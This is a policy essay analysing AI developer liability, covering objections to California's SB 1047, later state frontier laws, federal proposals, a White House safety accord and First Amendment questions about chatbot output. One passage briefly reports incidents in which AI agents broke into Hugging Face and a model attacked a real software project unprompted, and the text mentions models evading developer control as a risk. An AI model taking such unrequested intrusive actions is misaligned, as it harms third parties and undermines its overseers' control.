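Meta, which lets other companies download and adapt its Llama models, complained in June that the bill placed "disproportionate obligations on model developers", as Government Technology reported. In September, the California Chamber of Commerce warned of "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability".

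The chamber was mostly wrong about the final text, which required a developer to take reasonable care but not to guarantee the result. The definition of critical harm also covered a disaster only if the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled it. When someone combined the model with other software, the developer was responsible only if the model had materially contributed to what the combination could do. The chamber did have one good point, because the separate ban on release did not mention care.

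Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, told Government Technology that a company that imposes a severe risk on the public "without good justification" should take responsibility for the consequences. This fairly summarizes negligence law, and it applies to Meta too, since Meta decides whether to release a model.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a more careful argument in a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, who had described the bill as adding little to existing liability. The firm replied that existing liability is limited because software companies usually have contracts with their users, and California courts generally do not let one party to a contract sue the other in negligence for purely financial losses. The firm was right that the bill went beyond tort law, most obviously by letting the state fine developers. But the rule about contracts would not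 protect a developer whose model enabled a chemical attack, because the victims would have physical injuries and most would have no contract with the developer.

Andreessen Horowitz also pointed out that federal law already makes it a crime to build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Those laws punish the attacker but do little to discourage a developer from carelessly supplying the attacker, and the threat of prison will not deter a terrorist who expects to die in the attack.

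### Vague terms and missing standards

Andreessen Horowitz called the bill "troublingly vague" when it still required developers to give "reasonable assurance" of safety, a phrase the text explained only by saying that it did not mean certainty. Amendments two weeks later replaced it with "reasonable care", a standard that courts routinely apply. The firm also thought the definition of artificial intelligence was broad enough to include many ordinary tools, but this hardly mattered because the bill's threshold of $100 million in training compute excluded them.

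A stronger version of the complaint is that nobody had agreed on how to test for catastrophic risk. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, a Meta executive accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". In a letter from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren, then the committee's senior Democrat, similarly objected that the bill tied liability to guidance the government had not yet written.

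The final text required developers only to "consider" such guidance. The absence of standards can also help a defendant, because a court is unlikely to find a developer careless for skipping a test that doesn't exist. Developers would still have to make difficult choices without knowing how a court would later judge those choices. But a legislature that waits for settled standards may wait a long time, since companies have less reason to develop them while no law requires any.

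Andreessen Horowitz also objected that company officers would have had to describe uncertain risks under penalty of perjury. It expected lawyers to respond by listing every conceivable danger, which would make the statements useless. The amendments removed the reference to perjury but still required a senior officer to sign an annual statement assessing how bad a disaster the model could cause and whether the protocol might fail to prevent it. The incentive to list every danger would have been weaker but still present.

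### Startups and open models

Wiener said the $100 million threshold would protect startups. Andreessen Horowitz answered that many AI startups, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But the threshold applied to spending on computing for a single model, not to money raised. Few startups spent that much on one model in 2024, and a startup that could do so could also afford a safety team.

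The firm's other claims are weaker still. It noted that at least three existing models exceeded 3×10^25 operations and predicted that the number of such models would at least triple within a year. But the bill used that threshold for fine-tuning a covered model. The firm was counting the original training of models such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, for which the threshold was 10^26. The firm also claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way, but a startup that adapted someone else's model cheaply had no duties under the bill.

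Lofgren and Eshoo feared a more indirect effect, that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies might shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. They also thought the bill would push developers away from open release, which lets small firms use models they could not afford to train. The final text offered a little protection. It reserved one of the nine seats on the board overseeing the rules for a member of the open-source community, and it barred anyone with a financial interest in a regulated company from serving on the board. But a careful developer might still have had to keep a very dangerous model's weights private.

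Lofgren and Eshoo added that a developer could publish such a model in another state, and Californians could then download it. This is a good argument for a federal duty but a weaker one against a state law. California is too large a market for most developers to abandon, and the state could write the duty to cover anyone who offers a model there.

One practical complaint was about how the shutdown requirement would affect startups that build on other companies' models. In the House Science Committee Democrats' letter, Lofgren wrote that nobody would build a product on a model if its developer "could pull the plug at any time". The amended bill required a shutdown capability only for copies that the developer controlled, and a company that rents out a model over the internet can already switch it off.

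The other complaint, from the chamber, was that the identity checks on cloud customers were "industry-killing". But the checks would have applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model, so nearly all startups would not have faced them.

### Regulating models or regulating uses

Andreessen Horowitz argued that American technology law normally applies when a product reaches consumers, leaving companies free to research and publish. Many critics prefer rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, because the harm is easier to identify and the business using the system understands the setting.

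Rules on use work well for businesses that want to obey the law but do little against criminals, and there are some precautions that only the developer can take. A hospital that uses a model cannot stop thieves from stealing the model's weights from the developer or retrain the model to refuse requests from terrorists. A statute can regulate both the developer and the hospital, making the developer responsible for the model's dangerous capabilities and the hospital responsible for relying on it too heavily. The federal Great American AI Act makes a similar distinction. According to Roll Call, it would displace state laws on the development of models but leave states free to regulate their use.

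Lofgren and Eshoo also suggested tighter federal control of the physical tools needed to make weapons, as an alternative to regulating models. A novice with perfect instructions still needs materials and equipment, and controls on these would work whichever model the novice had used. Congress should probably tighten these controls whether or not it regulates models. But an attacker needs no special materials to break into a hospital's computers, so the case for a duty on developers is strongest for cyberattacks.

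Both also criticized the bill for focusing on speculative dangers instead of proven ones, such as scams and nonconsensual sexual images. This view was reasonable in August 2024 but is harder to defend after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model attacked a real software project during a government test. Neither incident came close to the bill's definition of critical harm, but in both, models took serious actions that nobody had asked for.

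### A patchwork of state laws

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 mainly on the grounds that Congress should regulate frontier models. It argued that chemical and biological weapons are a matter of national security, that federal agencies have the necessary expertise, and that states competing for the same few specialists would weaken everyone's efforts. It also argued that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation. Its letter did not criticize the standard of reasonable care.

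The point about expertise is strong. California's attorney general cannot see classified intelligence about weapons programmes, and the final bill gave the office no technical staff of its own. However, OpenAI's alternative depended on federal action that did not last. OpenAI praised Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It also endorsed a bill to establish the government's AI Safety Institute in law, but the bill lapsed that month. In its August letter, Anthropic had agreed that these risks might in theory belong with the federal government but doubted that Congress would act in time. As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a frontier safety law.

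State laws have also diverged less than companies feared. New York rewrote its RAISE Act to match California's definitions, and Illinois passed a broadly similar law. A duty of reasonable care adds less to the problem than detailed rules do, because national companies already cope with differences in negligence law between states. Conflicting technical requirements would be a better reason for Congress to intervene.

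In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the Great American AI Act the best federal frontier-safety proposal so far, but thinks it would be harmful on balance as written because it would displace state law so broadly.

Andreessen Horowitz raised a constitutional version of the objection, arguing that SB 1047 would burden interstate commerce far more than it helped California. The firm complained that the bill did not require developers to have any connection with the state, which contradicted its claim that they could escape the bill by moving away. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs affected. An AI statute would be in a similar legal position if it applied to models that companies offer in California, so a drafter should include that condition.

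### Competition with China

Andreessen Horowitz warned that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was the worst time to burden American ones. Lofgren and Eshoo thought the United States was ahead but could lose its lead. OpenAI argued for federal rules, which it expected to help America compete.

A duty of care that delayed American models by several months could matter, because Chinese developers are only some months behind. But the duty would have applied to any company offering a model in California, including Chinese companies, though the state might have struggled to enforce it against them. The bill would also have required developers to protect their weights against foreign intelligence services. A Chinese laboratory would gain far more time by stealing an American model than it would from an American company's delay for safety tests.

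The argument about China also conflicts with the argument about open models. Andreessen Horowitz wanted more open release, which gives Chinese companies the same access as everyone else. There may be good reasons to accept that, but anyone who accepts it cannot easily claim that a few weeks of testing would endanger America's lead.

### Evidence on cost and innovation

Neither side estimated in dollars what the bill would have cost a developer, including in the letters from OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, Lofgren and Anthropic.

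Anthropic provided the closest thing to direct evidence. It had applied its own safety policy to two major product launches and found it "a reasonable burden" for a company that could afford to train a covered model. Anthropic wrote that policy itself and was free to change it, so its experience is weak evidence of what audits or lawsuits would cost, but it is still more useful than a prediction from a company that had not tried anything similar.

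A rough calculation suggests that compliance would have been a heavier burden for a company just above the bill's cost threshold than for the largest developers, which gives some support to the concern about competition. If a developer needed 20 specialists to comply, at $500,000 a year each, the $10 million total would be 10% of the computing cost of a $100 million model, the cheapest the bill covered, but only 1% of that of a $1 billion model. Delays to releases could cost much more than staff, but nobody has good figures for either.

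As evidence about California's business climate, Andreessen Horowitz cited the state's ninth-place ranking in 2023 for the number of new technology businesses and the loss of technology jobs in San Francisco and San Jose between 2022 and 2023. These figures predate the bill and reflect high interest rates, housing costs and other factors. The firm also noted that Apple and Meta were withholding some AI products from Europe because of EU rules. Those decisions show that companies will sometimes skip a large market, but Apple was worried about a competition law and Meta mainly about privacy law, so neither case shows how companies would respond to a duty of care against catastrophes.

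SB 53 could eventually provide better evidence. Since it took effect in January 2026, the leading companies have kept releasing new models rapidly. But because SB 53 is much less demanding than SB 1047, this shows only that disclosure rules haven't stopped them.

### The laws that passed after the veto

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts to advise on frontier models. Wiener then rewrote his next bill, SB 53, to follow their recommendations. He said the bill would turn the companies' existing voluntary commitments into law and create a level playing field, according to a press release from the California State Senate.

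Anthropic endorsed SB 53, contrasting its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It had described SB 1047 less harshly in August 2024, when it called the protocols required by the amended bill "flexible policies", with the details left to each company.

None of the three state frontier laws contains an enforceable general duty of care. The table compares them with SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

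| Text | Duty of reasonable care | Ban on unreasonably risky release | Compulsory independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Yes | Yes | Annual |
| California SB 53 (2025) | No; "due care" appears only in the findings | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | No; "due care" appears only in the findings | No; the amendment removed it | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | No | No | Annual, from 2028 |

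The legislative findings in the California and New York laws create no obligation. A court might use them to interpret an unclear provision, but neither law has an operative clause on care to interpret. The nearest equivalent is the requirement that large developers follow the safety frameworks they publish, which holds each company to its own promises.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a July 2026 note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Those audits could be useful evidence in a negligence case, because if an auditor reports that a company ignored a known weakness, the company will find it much harder to claim later that it was unaware.

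The penalties have also shrunk. A first fine under SB 1047 could have reached 10% of a model's computing cost, or more than $10 million for any model the bill covered. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic eventually got the 15-day deadline for incident reports that it had requested in 2024, though New York set a 72-hour deadline.

CSIS found that only the more modest bills passed, and the three laws fit that pattern. The laws constrain a company least when it promises little, whereas a duty of care would let a court judge that company by its competitors' practices.

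### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI has moved from opposing state regulation to proposing federal rules. In Illinois, it first supported SB 3444, which included a shield against liability, then disowned the shield in May 2026. On June 2 it published a blueprint for a federal framework. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders the same week. OpenAI now accepts that governments should require serious testing of the most capable models, which is a real change, but it still prefers that the federal government set the requirement.

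Anthropic also published a framework in June, and its position on enforcement has changed more. In 2024 it wanted the state to act mostly after a catastrophe. Anthropic (2026) lists ways for an agency to act beforehand, including fines for releasing a model "with inadequately mitigated risks" and bans on further releases until the developer corrects a violation.

The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to:

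- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- test for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research;
- publish a report on those risks at least every six months;
- hire an independent evaluator to review that report;
- protect their models from theft and report serious incidents within 15 days.

This list contains no general duty of care. The closest item is the agency's proposed power to act when an assessment finds that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. But one suggested limit on that power would bar the agency from relying on its own view of the risk. If the developer and its evaluator both missed a danger, the agency might be unable to act, while a court applying a duty of care could ask whether they should have found it.

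Anthropic's framework protects existing negligence claims better than most proposals. The company argues that Congress should not displace state tort claims, and that obeying the federal rules should not give a developer immunity or even a presumption that it behaved properly.

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had privately offered members of Congress a draft bill. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic has kept the text confidential. The press accounts describe no duty of care and the June framework has none, so the draft probably has none either.

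The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) also reports. Kyrylenko's *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (2026) attributes the figure of 50 to Anthropic, but California's SB 53 uses the same figure.

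The list of causes is a bigger problem than the number. According to Bot Mutiny, the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. A model that helped terrorists make a nerve agent would apparently not qualify, however many people it endangered. Adding chemical weapons to the list would fix this. Requiring the risk to be imminent would also exclude a developer that was careless about a serious but less immediate danger, which a duty of care handles best.

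Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, so evaluators would have much the same conflict of interest as the FRONTIER Act's verifiers. The June framework had suggested better protections, including a common industry fund and random assignment of evaluators to developers.

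### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord initially had no deadlines.

The administration's AI task force agreed on the first measures with the companies on December 3. By December 31, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors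 to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

The companies must choose their auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due, which is an awkward order. Hiring an auditor by the deadline will also show very little about safety until the auditor has examined something. Faisal notes that the accord sets no penalty for missing a date.

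The accord creates no duty of care, but it could affect how courts apply the existing one. If all six companies employ outside auditors, a jury may see an audit as normal practice, and a developer that went without one would have to explain why. A company that promised an audit and ignored the results would be in an even worse position. This effect depends on the companies keeping their promises, because a practice they don't follow would be poor evidence of reasonable care.

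The White House has been considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A binding version would make the audits compulsory but wouldn't specify what a developer must do about a danger an auditor finds. A clause requiring reasonable care to correct the danger would fill that gap. It would also require less of companies than SB 1047 did, because the auditor would already have identified the problem.

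## Free-speech and civil-liberties objections

Civil-liberties groups share some of the industry's doubts about a duty of care, but they worry more about the people who use the models. Suppose many users ask a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. Most are parents, carers and patients, and a few are considering suicide. A developer that could be held liable for a death might refuse to answer any of them. Even if the statute never mentions speech, it would then have kept lawful medical information from the public.

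### Collateral censorship

Collateral censorship occurs when an intermediary, a company that carries other people's speech, suppresses lawful speech because it fears liability for it. The law professor Michael Meyerson introduced the term in 1995, and Jack Balkin of Yale developed the idea in 1999. The Supreme Court had addressed the same concern in 1959, when it overturned the conviction of a Los Angeles bookseller under an ordinance that punished shops for stocking obscene books even if they did not know the contents. The Court reasoned that under such a law booksellers would stock only books they had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books too.

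An intermediary gives in to a legal threat more easily than a speaker does because it has less to gain from the speech. In *Election Speech and Collateral Censorship*, Sadeghi (2019) gives the example of a billboard company that refused a nonprofit's campaign advertisement after being threatened with legal action. The nonprofit cared about the election, but the company would have earned only a rental fee. This difference is central to Felix Wu's *Collateral Censorship* (2011), which argues that the problem is an intermediary censoring more than the original speaker would have under the same threat.

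A developer's position is slightly different, because nobody else wrote the chatbot's answer. But the developer still earns very little from each answer, while the user may gain a lot. Suppose a million people a year ask the painkiller question, and each answer is worth $1 to the user and 1 cent to the developer. Together, the answers also create a 1 in 20 chance of a death, which a court would value at $10 million, so the expected harm is $500,000. Users gain $1 million, so the public is better off if the model answers. But a developer that had to pay for the harm would compare $10,000 in earnings with $500,000 in expected liability, and refuse everyone.

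A filter helps, but the developer still has reason to make it too strict. Suppose 100 of the million users are in danger and account for all of the harm. A moderate filter refuses 90 of them and 2% of everyone else, about 20,000 people. A strict filter refuses 99 of them and 30% of everyone else, about 300,000 people. Moving from the moderate filter to the strict one costs users $280,000 and prevents only $45,000 of expected harm, so the public loses more than it gains, but the change costs the developer only $2,800.

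This calculation assumes strict liability. Under a duty of care, a court that applied the Hand test well would count the users' loss and find the moderate filter reasonable. The developer would then owe nothing for the remaining harm and have no reason to choose the strict filter. But with $45,000 at stake and a cost of $2,800, it would choose the strict filter anyway if it saw more than about a 1 in 16 chance of a jury wrongly finding it liable, even before counting legal fees. A duty of care therefore causes less over-blocking than strict liability, though a vague duty could lose most of that advantage.

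### The Kids Online Safety Act

Much of the argument over AI duties began with the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a social media bill that senators first introduced in 2022. The Senate version would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors when creating and implementing "any design feature". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), these harms include suicidal behaviour, eating disorders, sexual exploitation, and depression or anxiety related to compulsive use.

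The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act in July 2024 by 91 votes to 3, over the opposition of the American Civil Liberties Union, which urged the House to protect free speech. A House substitute that September kept a section on the duty of care (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7891*, 2024), but the bill lapsed without a full House vote. In December 2024 the Senate sponsors negotiated new wording with the social network X that bars officials from enforcing the duty based on users' viewpoints (EDUCAUSE Review, *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act*). The sponsors kept that wording when they reintroduced the bill in 2025.

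On June 29, 2026, the House voted 267 to 117 to pass a package called the KIDS Act, which has no duty of care (EDUCAUSE Review, *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act*, 2026). But on August 5, a Senate committee approved by voice vote its own version, which keeps the duty.

The disagreement is partly about wording. The House text requires "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a shorter list of harms. An industry source quoted in Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) found this standard more familiar than a duty of care, although a duty of care is ordinarily a duty to act reasonably. The House list leaves out suicide, eating disorders, depression and anxiety, the harms most closely connected to what a child reads. The choice of harms therefore matters more to concerns about censorship than whether the bill uses the phrase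 "duty of care".

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, shares ITIF's fear that KOSA would make companies block lawful material, regardless of the bill's disclaimers. Its letter to the committee, *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), warns that platforms might close forums where people help one another recover from addiction, because a state official could later say they had contributed to the harm.

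This objection applies only partly to AI. A chatbot's refusal does not silence other users, as removing a forum would, but the person who asked still loses the information and may have nobody else to ask. Most chatbots would also fall outside the House's definition of a platform, which covers only services whose main purpose is sharing content that users create.

### What the groups say about AI bills

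In its letter, EFF criticized two chatbot bills. It objected to the CHATBOT Act because the bill would require AI companies to offer parents a "full record" of a teenager's conversations and tools for analysing them. It objected to the Youth AI Privacy Act because that bill would let companies collect known minors' data to test for "harm to users", a phrase EFF considers too vague, and would restrict features such as notifications. Neither objection is mainly about a developer's duty to make its model safe.

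When the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, criticized TRAIGA, a Texas AI bill, it opposed placing broad liability on developers for what a model might produce. It has also warned about laws that give developers a reason to suppress lawful outputs or restrict what models can do, and it urges officials to use existing laws against unlawful conduct first. But negligence is existing law, and FIRE also fears negligence suits over chatbot output. Its approach would leave fraud and defamation claims in place, but might leave little recourse for the family of someone injured by a chatbot's careless advice.

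EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), another digital-rights group, took a more moderate position in a joint brief in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. They argued that the First Amendment covers chatbot output, but accepted that the government can regulate chatbots if the rules are appropriately tailored to the harm, which leaves room for a duty of care.

Other civil-liberties groups support liability. In early 2026, EPIC and two consumer and children's organizations published a model bill that treats chatbots as products, in the same category as chargers that catch fire or airbags that fail. More than 70 organizations have endorsed the bill.

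These statements mostly concern children, companionship and discrimination, so opposition to a chatbot bill does not show that a group would oppose something like SB 1047.

### Is a model's output speech?

The First Amendment restricts the government, but it can also defeat a private lawsuit. The Supreme Court held in 1964 that a court exercises government power when it awards damages for speech. If a model's output counts as speech, a developer can therefore invoke the amendment against a statute, a fine or a negligence claim.

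A model has no constitutional rights of its own, so someone else's rights must be at stake. There are three candidates:

- **The developer** chooses the training data and decides which answers to reward. EFF gives the example of a company that rewards answers matching the scientific consensus on climate change, or rewards the opposite.
- **The user who writes the prompt** may be using the model to express something, as when a campaigner has it draft a leaflet. FIRE bases its case on the rights of developers and users.
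- **The user who reads the answer** has a right to receive information. In *The Listener's First Amendment*, Christian Dobson Santiago considers this the strongest basis because it does not depend on what the machine is.

Dobson Santiago's main precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda. Americans who wanted to read the propaganda had a constitutional right to receive it, even though the foreign governments that sent it may have had no rights under the US Constitution. He also discusses a court's refusal to hear a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat. He notes that the cat had no rights, but that the court did not decide whether someone who wanted to listen to it did.

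The listener argument is persuasive for a chatbot that explains the news or medicine, but much weaker for an AI agent that breaks into a company's network. The agent sends text to a computer, but nobody is trying to read that text, and the victim's complaint is about the intrusion.

TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) places the fear of chatbots in a long series of panics about new media and predicts that it will also look overblown. That history gives courts good reason to be careful, but it does not show that chatbots are like earlier media. America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) points out that a chatbot, unlike a library, can encourage a child to fall in love with it and hide the conversations from his parents.

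A court that found AI output to be speech would still have to decide whether the law could restrict it. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content, so the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. A law aimed at something other than content faces an easier test. Some speech, such as fraud and incitement to imminent lawless action, has little or no protection. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, therefore asks what a law is meant to do and how enforcing it would affect speech.

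Requiring approval before a model is released could also be challenged as a prior restraint, meaning a restriction that stops speech before it occurs. Courts are especially suspicious of these. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that computer source code is protected expression, and an open-weight developer could argue that publishing weights deserves the same protection. The government could reply that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, whereas nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. Enforcing a duty of care after release avoids part of this dispute, unlike a release ban such as SB 1047's.

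### Negligence claims over published information

Courts have long been reluctant to make publishers pay for careless statements. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court ruled for the publisher, holding that product liability did not cover the ideas in a book and that a publisher had no duty to check the accuracy of what it published.

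Developers can use this decision to their advantage. According to AEI, Character.AI cited a long line of cases in which courts had dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to kill himself.

But the *Winter* court distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. It compared a chart to a compass and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product. If a user photographs a mushroom and a model labels it safe to eat, the model seems closer to the compass. It also gives advice about one mushroom to one person, as an expert would, and experts can be liable for careless advice even though they give it in words. The developer's best defense is that it never agreed to act as the user's expert, but that would be less convincing if it advertised the model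 for identifying mushrooms.

### Garcia and the cases after it

Character Technologies invoked the First Amendment when it asked the court to dismiss Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

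The ruling was narrower than much of the commentary suggests, because the judge left open whether a language model's output is speech. Her reasoning was still thin. She wrote that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, treats this passage as a sign of confusion. FIRE has argued that if output is not speech, the government could regulate it without any constitutional limit. It filed its own brief asking for an immediate appeal, but the judge did not send the question to the appeals court.

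Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No appellate decision followed, and the ruling does not bind other judges.

Defamation cases have gone differently. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described a radio host, Mark Walters, as an embezzler. She applied the usual rule that a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. That rule comes from the First Amendment, so the judge in effect treated the output as speech. In July 2026 Google failed to end a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI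 Defamation Suit*, 2026).

A pending case may matter more for a duty of care. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. She has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her husband was never a user, so the company would be relying on the gunman's right to receive information to defeat a victim's claim.

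### Duties aimed at design

KOSA's supporters reply that a duty can govern a product's design without governing speech. The Center for Countering Digital Hate argues in *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids' Online Safety Right* that the Senate bill concerns how platforms operate and leaves people free to say what they like.

Courts have accepted this distinction in some lawsuits. In 2022 a federal court let a claim proceed against Omegle, a video-chat site that paired strangers at random, because pairing children with adults was a flaw in the service regardless of what they said to each other. Social media companies also lost cases in New Mexico and California in 2026. On August 10 a federal appeals court refused to hear Meta's early appeal in a group of design cases. According to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), the court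 found that it lacked jurisdiction and did not decide who was right.

Statutes have fared worse against free-speech objections than lawsuits have. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine maintains that courts have consistently rejected design and duty-of-care mandates on companies that carry speech (DWT 2026). The firm has a stake in this account because it brought many of those cases, but the account is well supported. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking part of California's Age-Appropriate Design Code. The law had required companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce the risk. The court thought the state was making companies act as its censors.

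A developer would cite that decision against any statute requiring it to assess what its model might tell people. The state could reply that a great deal of lawful material counts as "harmful content", but very little of it gives detailed help with a nerve agent.

The distinction between design and speech is also harder to apply to chatbots. Dobson Santiago compares them with a lawnmower that has no blade guard, which is defective regardless of anything it communicates. If a company designs a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with intimate and manipulative messages, the defect is the messages themselves. A court would have to ask whether the rule targets an idea or the way the company built the product, however the rule is labeled.

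### Weapons, self-harm and politics

Besides aiming the duty at design, a drafter can protect speech by limiting the duty to catastrophes or by expressly excluding protected speech from it. How well each works depends on the subject.

Limiting the duty to catastrophes works best for **information on weapons**. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, and SB 1047's exclusion for publicly available information would also have protected most ordinary chemistry answers. Some over-blocking would remain, mostly affecting toxicologists, vaccine researchers and arms-control experts. A developer could reduce it by giving verified researchers wider access.

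Precedent supports liability for intentionally helping criminals, but is less clear about carelessness. In 1997 a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a murder manual that a killer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for purposes of the motion, that it intended to help criminals. An AI developer has no such intent, but a court might still uphold a duty to avoid helping criminals carelessly, because the danger is much greater than with a murder manual. A duty aimed at design is also easier to defend on free-speech grounds, since protecting weights from theft and suspending suspicious accounts do not require the developer to remove any idea from the model's answers.

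Self-harm advice is a harder case. A duty limited to catastrophes does not cover it, which avoids restricting speech but leaves the protection of children to other laws. A duty covering product design can address how long sessions last, whether the chatbot claims to love the user, and whether it offers a crisis line, but it runs into free-speech problems when the complaint is about a particular sentence. In 1987 a federal appeals court overturned a verdict against *Hustler* magazine over the death of a 14-year-old who had tried a dangerous sexual practice described in an article, because the article had not incited him.

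A chatbot may have information that its user is suicidal, whereas a magazine article addresses a general audience. Courts have treated speech aimed at one vulnerable person differently from speech to the general public. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on "encouraging" suicide but upheld a ban on assisting it, even when the assistance consists of words. Legislators could draw the same distinction, so that a duty of care covers a chatbot that gives a suicidal user a method but not one that discusses assisted dying with a student.

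KOSA's exclusion for content that minors seek out would not transfer well to chatbots. The U.S. House of Representatives (2025) version let minors continue "deliberately and independently searching for, or specifically requesting, content". That is sensible for a social network, where the main worry is what an algorithm recommends to a child. But users request nearly everything a chatbot produces, so the same words in an AI bill could exempt a chatbot that answered a child's request for a suicide method. The clause's other part, which protects information about preventing harm, is worth copying.

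**Political speech** is safest under a duty that covers only catastrophic harm, because an argument about immigration or tax does not help anyone make a weapon. It is most at risk under a broad duty like Senator Blackburn's, which does not define harm. Focusing a broad duty on design would not protect political speech much, because the training that makes a model lean left or right is itself a design choice.

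KOSA's viewpoint clause would help, but a drafter should change it first. It bars enforcement based on "the viewpoint of users", and a model's answer may not express the user's viewpoint. Officials could therefore argue that the clause does not stop them from punishing a developer for the model's own political slant. A clause covering the viewpoint of "any lawful prompt or output" would prevent this.

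A duty that covers damage to reputation also needs an exception. A developer that must take reasonable care not to harm politicians' reputations may train its model to avoid discussing accusations against them, just when voters want to know about the accusations. The duty would also conflict with the actual-malice rule, which requires public figures suing for defamation to prove more than carelessness. The simplest solution is to leave reputational harm to defamation law.

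### Surveillance and identity checks

A duty of care can also threaten privacy. The $20 million monitoring system in the earlier examples would catch attackers by examining users' conversations, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. If a court held a developer careless for not monitoring, it would in effect require developers to read these conversations.

EFF makes a similar point about the CHATBOT Act, warning that a permanent record of teenagers' conversations would attract hackers, identity thieves and people involved in lawsuits. A duty-of-care statute could limit the damage by requiring courts to weigh the loss of privacy from any precaution against its benefits. It could also require automated screening before any employee reads a conversation, and early deletion of unflagged conversations. Another precedent is federal law on child sexual abuse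 images, which requires online services to report the images they discover but not to search for them.

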